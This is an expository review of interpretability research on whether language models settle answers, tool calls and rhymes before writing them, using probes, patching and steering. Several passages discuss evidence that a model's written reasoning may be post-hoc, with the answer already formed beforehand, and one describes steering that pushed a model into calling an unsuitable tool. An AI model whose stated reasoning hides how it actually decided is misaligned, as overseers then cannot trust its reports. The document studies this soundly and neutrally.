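Multiple-choice questions make it easier to separate selecting the right option from producing its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. At the line break after the last option, a probe could identify the correct option from the middle layers, but near the opening bracket where the answer letter would go, it could do so reliably only from late layers. The researchers then shuffled the letters while keeping the options in the same order. The probe at the line break still identified the right option's position but not its new letter, while the late layers near the bracket contained the new letter.

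The model seems to have two states, something like a verdict on the options and something like readiness to write a letter. Patching also suggests two states. When Wong and colleagues patched the part of the activation that identifies the winning option, the patch had almost no effect at the line break but a large effect at the bracket. But patching a simpler signal, which marks each option as right or wrong, did affect the answer when they matched options by letter. The earlier evaluation therefore seems to contribute to the answer, even if it doesn't control the letter directly.

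An experiment by Gupta and colleagues supports the reading that the state near the bracket is at least about what to write. They took an activation from a run in which Pythia was classifying a film review and patched it into a run on a multiple-choice exam question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they patched a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative", neither of which was an option. We would expect this if the late activation carried a readiness to say one of those words, but not if it carried only a belief about the film. That readiness might still be only a prediction of the next word, which would have the same effect on the output.

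Telling the model to name the wrong capital of Texas would be a more direct test, but these experiments on facts and options called for correct answers, so they leave the question open. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) offers a partial parallel, using the logit lens to trace where models suppress the correct answer when counting characters. A model that encodes the right count but writes a different one has the information without being ready to state it.

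### Can an intention last only a few layers?

These states may still count as intentions even if they are brief or later layers can overturn them, because intentions for immediate action can also be brief and open to change. For example, a tennis player who starts to play a forehand but switches to a backhand when the ball swerves did briefly intend to play the forehand.

This reply answers the objection from brevity, but it doesn't show that the early leading answers are intentions. The tennis player changed her shot because of something she saw, whereas the model receives no new text between layer 30, where "Dallas" leads, and layer 31, where "Austin" does. The activation at the city's name had also stopped affecting the answer by layer 25. The switch looks more like the end of a calculation than a change of mind, in which case the model never intended to say "Dallas".

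The reply is stronger for answers that take the lead late, such as Qwen's choice of letter, but their persistence is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems. Each layer adds to what it receives, so a word can stay in the lead because no later layer counteracts it. Zahedi and colleagues showed how easily this happens by adding the direction for an arbitrary capital to Gemma's activation at the last token. The addition was as large as the activation, and from layer 7 on, the planted capital became the top prediction at least 90 per cent of the time. Its survival through the remaining layers is not evidence that the model was committed to it. To be stable in Bratman's sense, an answer would have to stay in the lead despite some consideration that favoured a rival.

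Even a brief intention also has to guide what the agent does. When the answer is a single token, the forward pass ends with that token's probability, so the state has nothing left to guide. In a longer answer, the state could guide the later tokens. For three-token facts, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 in Pythia, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. They suggest that the first token may need more layers because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. If they are right, a state that forms before the model writes "New" might already concern "York City". But "City" may simply be easy to guess after "New York", and the layer at which each token becomes the top prediction isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

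## Is the answer fixed before the model writes its reasoning?

If a model has already settled on an answer by the end of the prompt, that answer could influence the whole chain of thought, while an answer that forms only a few layers before the model writes it comes too late to influence much. Researchers have looked for these early answers by training probes on the activations just before the reasoning starts.

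### To call a tool or not

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model's choice of whether to call a tool. Calling a tool means writing a command for another program to carry out, such as a weather lookup. The researchers gave models a user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and recorded whether the model called one. They concentrated on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small open models trained to reason in writing before they act.

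The requests came from two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that no tool fits. The researchers assembled the other from two parts of a collection called BFCL, one where a listed tool can handle the request and one where no listed tool fits.

They trained separate probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning, and measured each probe's AUROC. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model called a tool than to a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes had AUROCs above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them.

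The scores then dropped to a low about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces some uncertainty. The choice of probe position could also explain the dip. Each probe reads a single activation, and an activation in the middle of a sentence may mostly help predict the next few words. Later positions could still use activations from the end of the prompt through attention, even if a probe at those positions found nothing.

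The early and late probes agreed in more than 80 per cent of cases. If the model called a tool in about half the cases, two unrelated guesses would agree about half the time, so the link is fairly strong. When the probes disagreed, either one of them was wrong or the model's choice changed during its reasoning.

Even a very accurate early probe may be detecting something other than a choice. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, so it is clear from the prompt that the model has nothing to call. In the BFCL benchmark, requests that need a tool come from different parts of the collection than requests that don't need one. A probe could do well there by detecting whether a listed tool fits the request, or by picking up differences in how the parts are written. A state that represents whether a tool fits would help predict the choice, but it is descriptive, like a belief, and is not itself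 the choice.

### Steering towards the other choice

To test whether the early state affects what the model does, Esakkiraja and colleagues turned to steering. They averaged the last activation before the reasoning over the cases where the model called a tool (μ₊) and over the cases where it did not (μ₋), and took the difference:

*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

They then added a multiple of *v* to the activation *h*:

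*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away from calling one. In one example, the user writes "play baby Shark" and the only tool available sets the volume. The early probe gave a 0.16 probability of a tool call, and without steering the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With α at 12, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was about music and not volume, but it still called the tool and set the volume to 100.

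These are the shares of choices that steering reversed at the strongest setting, with 100 cases for each figure and reasoning switched on:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call to no tool call | No tool call to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none of the choices, so *v* seems related to tool calls in particular. But the experiment doesn't isolate the state before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed *v* from that state, then added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. Even if the model had made its choice only at the end of the reasoning, *v* would still have acted on that choice.

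The steering was also very strong. Since *v* is the average difference between the two kinds of case, setting α to 1 would move an average "no tool" activation to the average for tool calls. The results in the table use an α of 12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL, where the activations are much larger. With α at 4, steering reversed Qwen's choice on When2Call in only 10 per cent of the tool cases and 16 per cent of the no-tool cases.

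Steering had less effect when Qwen's reasoning was switched off. On When2Call, the strongest setting produced a tool call in 29 per cent of the cases that originally had none, compared with 62 per cent when the model reasoned. If steering worked by reversing a choice the model had already made, the reasoning should have added little. The gap suggests that much of the effect came through the reasoning, or that steering had more effect because it was applied to more tokens.

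One request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton shows how steering might change the model's decision through its reasoning. The early probe predicted a tool call with 0.9992 confidence, and the unsteered model searched for a salon straight away. Under steering, the model wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, much of it about whether the city's name needed a state after it, and then asked the user for more details. Steering may have reversed an early choice, or it may have made doubts more likely at every step until together they led to a different choice.

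### Answers to yes-or-no questions

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for signs of an answer before the reasoning began in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models can reason step by step when instructed, but they have no special training in reasoning. The questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a description, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the model's activation at the colon. The researchers shuffled whether A or B meant "yes", so the probe had to detect the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

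The probes were best at predicting the answer early when the model had least need to reason. They scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the anachronism and social questions, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic, where reasoning helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65 per cent of the logic questions right without reasoning and 90 per cent with it, while its accuracy on anachronisms hardly changed.

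In one of the anachronism questions, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model could recognise the mistake as it reads the sentence, without having decided on a reply. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as plausibility, rather than a state that amounts to "my answer is A". When they translated the probe directions into tokens, they found words such as "impossible". This seems more like a belief about the sentence than an intention to give a particular answer.

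Their steering was more effective than adding a random direction of the same size, but it has the same weakness as the tool experiment because they steered at every token after the prompt, including those in the final answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from steering the answer directly, and suggest stopping the steering before the model reaches it.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis on 50 questions it had answered correctly, for each combination of model and task. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed its answer at most 20 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that the answer existed before the reasoning, but it may show only that the model could reach the answer without the reasoning. The network had several more forward passes after the colon to work out the answer. On the logic questions, Qwen 2.5 3B never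 changed its answer when its reasoning was replaced, yet the probe at the colon predicted its answers poorly (0.69).

Replacing the reasoning with a misleading version had more effect. On the anachronism questions, where the early probes were nearly perfect, the models switched to the wrong answer 52 to 78 per cent of the time. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override them. The answer therefore wasn't fixed, but this doesn't rule out an early intention, since a person may also drop an intention on finding an argument against it.

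In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason, early probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had hardly more effect than a random push, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason form their answers mostly while reasoning. The failed steering only weakly supports this, because GPT-OSS 20B is also built differently, sending each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed another technique.

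### Twenty runs of one prompt

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used a question that models tend to get wrong. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommend walking, and reproduced the mistake in Qwen3-8B, which recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Letting the model reason for up to 4,096 tokens made little difference.

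Jo then tried to read the answer from the activations with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the model made its recommendation, the oracle reported "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. By that point, the model had often already done a good deal of reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle reported "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that went on to recommend walking. Its reports also depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. Even when the activations covered the recommendation itself, it reported "walk" in 2 of 16 runs under one wording and 11 of 16 under another.

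In six of the 22 runs, the model recommended driving. In five of those six, the oracle's output just before the recommendation was "walk". Jo's explanation is that walking is the model's default, which long reasoning sometimes overrides. Six runs are too few to establish this, but if Jo is right, the oracle had detected a leaning that could still change.

The repeated runs show, without relying on the oracle, that the model's state at the end of the prompt did not fix its answer. In one condition, Jo gave the model the bare question with reasoning switched on and sampled 20 responses, 17 of which recommended walking. The activations before the model generated its first token were the same in all 20 runs, because the text and the network's weights determine them. That shared state may have made "walk" likely, or it may have been an intention to say "walk" that the model abandoned in the other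 three runs.

### Answers that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, also studied a choice between acting and not acting, but found little sign of the choice before the reasoning. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to choose whether to speak up, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe on the model's activations predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added little. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

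An early probe can predict poorly because the probe itself is bad. To check for this, Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the same position in the prompt predicted this version's decisions with an AUROC of 0.997, so their method could evidently detect an early choice when there was one.

They also compared decisions within the same type of conversation. Mixing ordinary conversations with scenarios written to call for help made the early probes look better than they should have, because the probes could distinguish the two sources. The BFCL results of Esakkiraja and colleagues may have a similar problem, because their two kinds of case also came from different sources.

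Before the reasoning, a probe could tell fairly well what kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. It picked the right one of five kinds about half the time, and about a third of the time by the end. The model apparently registered what the situation was before it settled what to do. (The kind of help is a property of the conversation, so the early reading may just reflect that the model had understood the text.)

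The reasoning also changed what the model did. Without it, Qwen3-8B spoke up at 99 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23 per cent when it reasoned. Part of this difference comes from having a reasoning passage at all, whatever it says. But the content also had a modest but reliable effect. When Mendi and Bent kept the first half of the real reasoning, the decisions were closer to the original ones than when they used neutral filler.

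The timing result is limited because it comes from 196 short conversations that Mendi and Bent reconstructed, and because they took readings at only a few points in the reasoning. In full conversations, they found some early information about the choice that could not be inferred from the words alone, though much less than at the end.

For some questions, a model can't have the answer early because it needs the reasoning to work it out. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without reasoning, the models did little better than guessing. With reasoning, they went through the sequence digit by digit, and a probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer stayed around 50 per cent until they had counted the last digit, then jumped to over 90 per cent. On simpler tasks, the researchers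 found a rough signal of the answer early on, but it became reliable only near the end.

A model might still have an intention before it knows the answer, just as someone who sits down to add up a bill intends to state the total, whatever it turns out to be. A similar, more abstract intention could exist at the end of the prompt and guide the counting, but a probe for "even" or "odd" would not detect it.

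*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that question difficulty also mattered in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test made up largely of general knowledge, a probe could predict the model's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. Model size mattered too. On MMLU, a probe on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 did well almost at once, while a probe on a related model with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

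Their probe combined all the activations up to a given point. Probes that read a single activation did no better than chance at arbitrary points in the reasoning, which supports the suspicion that the dip in the tool experiment came from reading the wrong activations. Boppana and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and asked the model for its answer. On the easier test, this also produced the final answer early. But as with the ellipsis, the model had a few more forward passes after the cut, so it may have formed the answer only when asked.

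*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a more abrupt change. Almost all of the reasoning traces it covers, including gpt-oss-20b's work on maths problems, begin without a clear guess at the answer. Many then go straight to the final answer at one step, which the paper calls the commitment boundary. The steps after it seem to have no causal influence on the answer. This fits the idea that the answer is fixed partway through the reasoning. But the fact that an answer stays the same after that step is by itself weak evidence of commitment, as it is when a word keeps its lead through the last layers.

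### The final answer or the next name?

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, object that a probe for the final answer may be detecting something else, such as a word the model is about to write. Suppose a model is working out which of five people has the key, and its reasoning is about to say "It could be Maria, but she left early." Just before the model writes "Maria", its activations must contain the information needed to write her name. A probe could therefore output "Maria" as the final answer, even though the model is about to rule her out.

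To distinguish a model's final answer from the candidate it is about to name, Han and colleagues gave models puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only runs in which it had not yet named the right one and went on to answer correctly. At that token, they trained one probe to predict the candidate the model would name next and another to predict its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time and the second 22.1 per cent.

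Chance differs slightly for the two probes. With *K* candidates, a guess at the final answer is right one time in *K*. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would succeed one time in *K* − 1. Averaged over the puzzles, these levels were 18.6 per cent for the final answer and 23.4 per cent for the next name. Han and colleagues compared how far each probe rose above its own level:

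gap = (accuracy for next name − chance) − (accuracy for final answer − chance)

The gap is about 70 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B (about 73 − 3.5) and about 58 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

A probe could read the final answer in Qwen3.5-4B only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18 per cent of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy was 39 per cent four tokens before the answer and 86 per cent one token before. Two tokens after the model had written the answer, accuracy was back at 39 per cent.

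A weak probe might have missed the final answer, so Han and colleagues tested the probe by planting a signal for the right answer in the activations. The probe detected the signal even at a tenth of full strength. The model could still encode the answer in some other way that the probe would miss.

They also report a case that goes the other way. In Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on and questions from MMLU, they could read the final answer much more clearly than the next option. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, compared with 23 for the next option. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one only 12 per cent, so it was not simply detecting which option was right.

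Han and colleagues can't say why the results differ, because they changed the model, the questions, the probe and the positions all at once. They tried to separate the effects by testing two models on both tasks, but some of the probes failed to learn, and they did not treat that failure as evidence that the information was missing.

Their two tests of what causes the final answer were also inconclusive. In the first, they steered the activations towards a different candidate. As a check on the method, they steered at the point where the model writes its answer, where the effect should have been easiest to see, but the answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion. In the second, exploratory test, they replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70 per cent of the time, but its final answer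 changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without the swap. This suggests that the next name can change without changing the final answer, but the test wasn't designed to show that the swap had no effect on the answer.

The objection is weaker against probes at the end of the prompt. In the "baby Shark" example, the reasoning opens by restating the request, with or without steering, so the early probe was not reading a tool call the model was about to write. The objection applies better to the evidence that answers form late. Mendi and Bent's probe reached 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, when the decision was about to appear, and it may also have picked up a conclusion just stated in the reasoning. The late jump Xu and colleagues found is less open to doubt, because the model could not do much better than guess before it had counted the digits.

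### Telling a settled choice from a leaning

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that after Qwen3-8B had written only four tokens of reasoning about a maths problem, a probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the model's answer would be correct. This does not show that the model had already chosen an answer, because the probe did not predict what the answer would be. Part of the probe's success came from telling easy problems from hard ones, since its AUROC fell to 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. David also stopped every response at 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which responses would reach that limit.

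To check that a probe isn't just detecting easy questions, researchers can compare it with a classifier that sees only the prompt, as Mendi and Bent did. They can also look at the model's mistakes, as Han and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. If the probe predicts the model's wrong answers, it is picking up something about the model, but that might be a mistaken belief rather than a decision about what to answer. Telling the model to give a wrong answer, as with the capital of Texas, would separate the belief from the decision.

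Sampling the same prompt many times, as Jo did, can help test whether the model has settled on an answer or only leans towards it, since the runs start from the same state and then diverge. If the model had settled on "walk", chance differences in wording should rarely change its answer, but stating in its reasoning that the car has to be at the car wash should. If it only leaned towards "walk", the answer might change with the wording even in runs where the reasoning never mentions the car. Jo's ten runs that ended in "drive" are too few to distinguish these cases, but a larger set could be enough.

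A better causal test would change the activations only at the end of the prompt. If the model's answer changed, researchers could repeat the test while making the model keep its original reasoning word for word. If the answer still changed, it would have depended directly on those activations. If it went back to the original, they must have affected it through the written reasoning. That wouldn't rule out an intention, since people also carry out their intentions through intermediate steps, but it would mean that the answer was still open when the reasoning began.

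## Does the model plan a word before it writes the line?

In a rhyming couplet, a model could plan the rhyming word several words before writing it. A model that improvised the carrot couplet would choose a rhyme for "grab it" only when it reached the last word, where there might be no rhyming word that made sense. If it planned instead, it would choose "rabbit" first and then write a line that ends with that word.

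### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise rather than plan ahead. To test this, they built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment, replace the multilayer perceptrons. They traced backwards through this copy from the output "rabbit" to see which features had contributed to the word and how those features had affected one another.

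Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhyming with sounds such as "it" and "et". These rhyming features then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features contributed to another group of features at the end of the second line, which made the model more likely to write "rabbit".

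The researchers traced these steps in a copy of Haiku, so they are only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, the researchers changed features in Haiku. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" found in a different poem. They tried this at one position after another, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line. They promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison. They sampled 500 lines for each intervention and found that the structure of the line changed to suit its new ending.

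They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without the injection, the model continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both new lines lead naturally to the injected word, even though it doesn't rhyme with "light". Another line counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

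Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. The copy also uses Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them, so the traced path can't show why a later position drew on the line break. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs, chosen from cases where the method worked. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that they report no steering strengths or baseline probabilities for the experiment, which makes it hard to judge how strongly they had to steer the model.

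Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence than injecting "green", because it acts on features that the model switched on by itself. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat either test on Haiku, so other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### What counts as planning

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for concluding that a model about to write one word is already planning a later one.

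- **Future-token encoding:** an earlier position has a feature that favours the later word. To check, the researchers translate the feature into tokens, much as the logit lens does with activations, and look for the later word near the top of the list.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing that feature changes the next word, changes at least one word between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the text.

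They call it improvisation when a feature favours the later word but affects the text only just before the model writes that word. They use a "can't say" category when the later word already appears in the prompt or when suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

When Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the model continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both conditions at any point in the line. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the model seemed to combine cues about sound with a sense of compulsion from "had to grab". So a model can improvise a line that rhymes and makes sense, and a good line is not evidence that the model planned it.

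The same model did meet both conditions on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the command because the programming language counts from 0. When the researchers suppressed an early feature that favoured "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and "1" never appeared. This satisfies the definition, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the comma in order to reach the "1", because closing the bracket would have removed anything that would have followed the comma.

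*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets stricter criteria. Forward planning occurs when a representation of a future word or concept causes the model to produce it more than one token later. Backward planning occurs when that representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning without backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

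Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms. For backward planning to succeed, they require the words in between to make the planned word more likely. Roughly, in symbols:

P(planned word | words written with the plan) > P(planned word | words written without it)

The words "like a starving" pass this test for "rabbit" because "starving" can literally describe a rabbit but not a habit. The test matters for intention because an intention to end the line on a particular word should also guide the words before it.

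### Where the model keeps the rhyme

A probe might read the coming rhyme from a position that the model never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore distinguishes two findings. The weaker finding is that a probe can read the coming rhyme word much better from the activation at one position than from activations elsewhere. The stronger finding is that replacing that activation with one from a run with a different rhyme shifts the model's line towards that rhyme.

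In the largest models tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, probes predicted the rhyme word much better from the line break than from the words after it. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break, a distance at which probes on ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage over the next position also grew with model size, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

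For the stronger finding, Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines with different last words, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word of the line or at the line break, and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". These are the results when they replaced the activations at all layers at once, with 100 lines for each figure:

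| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. When they patched the model one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, then lost its influence around layer 30 of 62, just as the line break gained it. The effect at the line break peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33. They traced most of this effect to five attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions. These five heads copied information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

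In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme was readable at the line break but almost useless for redirecting the next line. The models drew on the last word of the first line instead. (The patching results rest on only five pairs of lines, though steering on a larger set gave the same picture for the three largest models.)

Maar and colleagues found a similar division when they steered 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words. As in the tool experiment, they steered along the difference between two groups' average activations, for example from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain". But they steered at a single token, and by only 1.5 times the average difference. When that token was the last word of the first line, steering could bring every model to the new rhyme, and most reached it about as often as they rhymed without steering.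 Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Maar and colleagues take the success of overwriting the activation at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui describe the same pattern more cautiously, saying that the models condition on the rhyme word. The two papers hardly differ about what happens, and Ma and Rui's description seems right. The model has to rhyme with that last word, so the word's activation carries its sound whether or not the model plans ahead. Overwriting it is close to editing the prompt. If a user changed "wing" to "height", even a model that improvised would end its next line with a different rhyme.

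Steering at the line break gives stronger evidence, because a line break has no sound, so the model must have moved information about the rhyme there. But that information may be only a requirement to rhyme with "light", which "night", "bright" and "sight" would all meet. The main measures in both papers count any word that rhymes, whereas the features in Haiku stood for particular words.

### Testing the line break in small models

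*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) found that intervening on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B changed the rhyme only at the final token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. The paper at first reported this as the same planning site found in Haiku. A later correction notes that Haiku's site was the line break, where intervening had no effect on the rhyme in these two models.

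Almost any feature that favours a word can raise its probability at the position just before it. Jacopin tried random features in the later paper and found that most of them also had their greatest effect at that position, though the effect was much smaller. A spike at the final token therefore shows where the model's output is easiest to change, but it is weak evidence of where the model chose its rhyme.

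Jacopin then had the models write the whole line and steered them at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, as in "Around the town, she went about." The line still ended on the poem's original rhyme, so the steering had changed the next word but faded before the last one. This could have been missed in a simple count, because a line that began with "around" and happened to end with it too would have counted as a successful change of rhyme.

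The features Jacopin had picked directly favour a word, so they might have missed a plan that took some other form. Jacopin therefore also replaced the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a poem that was identical except for the rhyme word just before the break. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The two activations were measurably different, so the line break contained some trace of the word before it, but Gemma 2 2B didn't use that trace to choose the rhyme.

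This fits what Nainani and colleagues found when they gave a version of the same model the carrot couplet. Jacopin acknowledges that it doesn't count against planning in Haiku, a much larger model. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break and the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. The way models split text might play a part. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate and show no effect. Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

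### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

The rhyme at the end of a line can change even if the model improvises every word before it. To test whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the last word, and gave them back to the models without the first line. One line, written after a line ending in "brick", was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model chose the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme, it should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", or another word that rhymes with "brick", more often than it completes lines written for other rhymes with such a word.

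All the models returned to a line's rhyme more often than chance, and they returned to the new rhyme in steered lines about as often as to the original rhyme in ordinary ones. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which would be hard to end with "sing" instead.

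Steering could produce some of the same results by changing the subject of the line. Lines that end in "light", "night" or "bright" probably share a theme of light and darkness as well as a sound, and their average activation may carry that theme. A model steered towards it might write "golden light" without planning a rhyme. A line about a bird may also lead to "sing" whether or not it has to rhyme with "wing". This explanation is less convincing for groups such as "king" and "ring", which share no obvious theme, but the test doesn't rule it out.

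Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They generated 985 first lines and looked for features that represent sounds at the end of each line. They then suppressed those features and boosted the ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Without this intervention, the largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed.

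But the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. They conclude that Qwen-3 plans couplets forward but shows little sign of planning them backward.

Their tracing of features suggests that Qwen-3 14B begins the second line with little planning, and that features marking the approaching end of the line then cause it to attend back to the first line and bring the rhyme sound forward. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The grammar calls for "lay", and we might expect this kind of error if the model leaves the rhyme until late.

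Something similar may happen even in models that use the line break. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. Transferring the steered outputs of just these heads recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets, but the heads usually made a significant difference only towards the end of the second line.

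### Why the results on backward planning differ

Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of model family can't explain all of the disagreement, but their tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering before asking the model for a last word, so any preference for the rhyme had to come from the line itself. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, which pushed the model towards the new rhyme whichever line it was finishing, so they could easily have missed a small effect from the words leading up to the rhyme.

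Another of their comparisons gives this some support. Without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly all of the original lines but in only about 60 per cent of the steered ones, so the original lines may have led up to that rhyme better. Hanna and Ameisen give the comparison little weight because they had selected original lines that rhymed, so those lines were almost certain to score high.

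The interventions also differed. Maar and colleagues used the whole average difference between two groups of lines, which may include a difference in subject, so their intervention could overstate backward planning by changing the theme. Hanna and Ameisen picked out features for particular sounds and say that their method misses a fair number of these features, so it could understate backward planning by changing only part of the rhyme.

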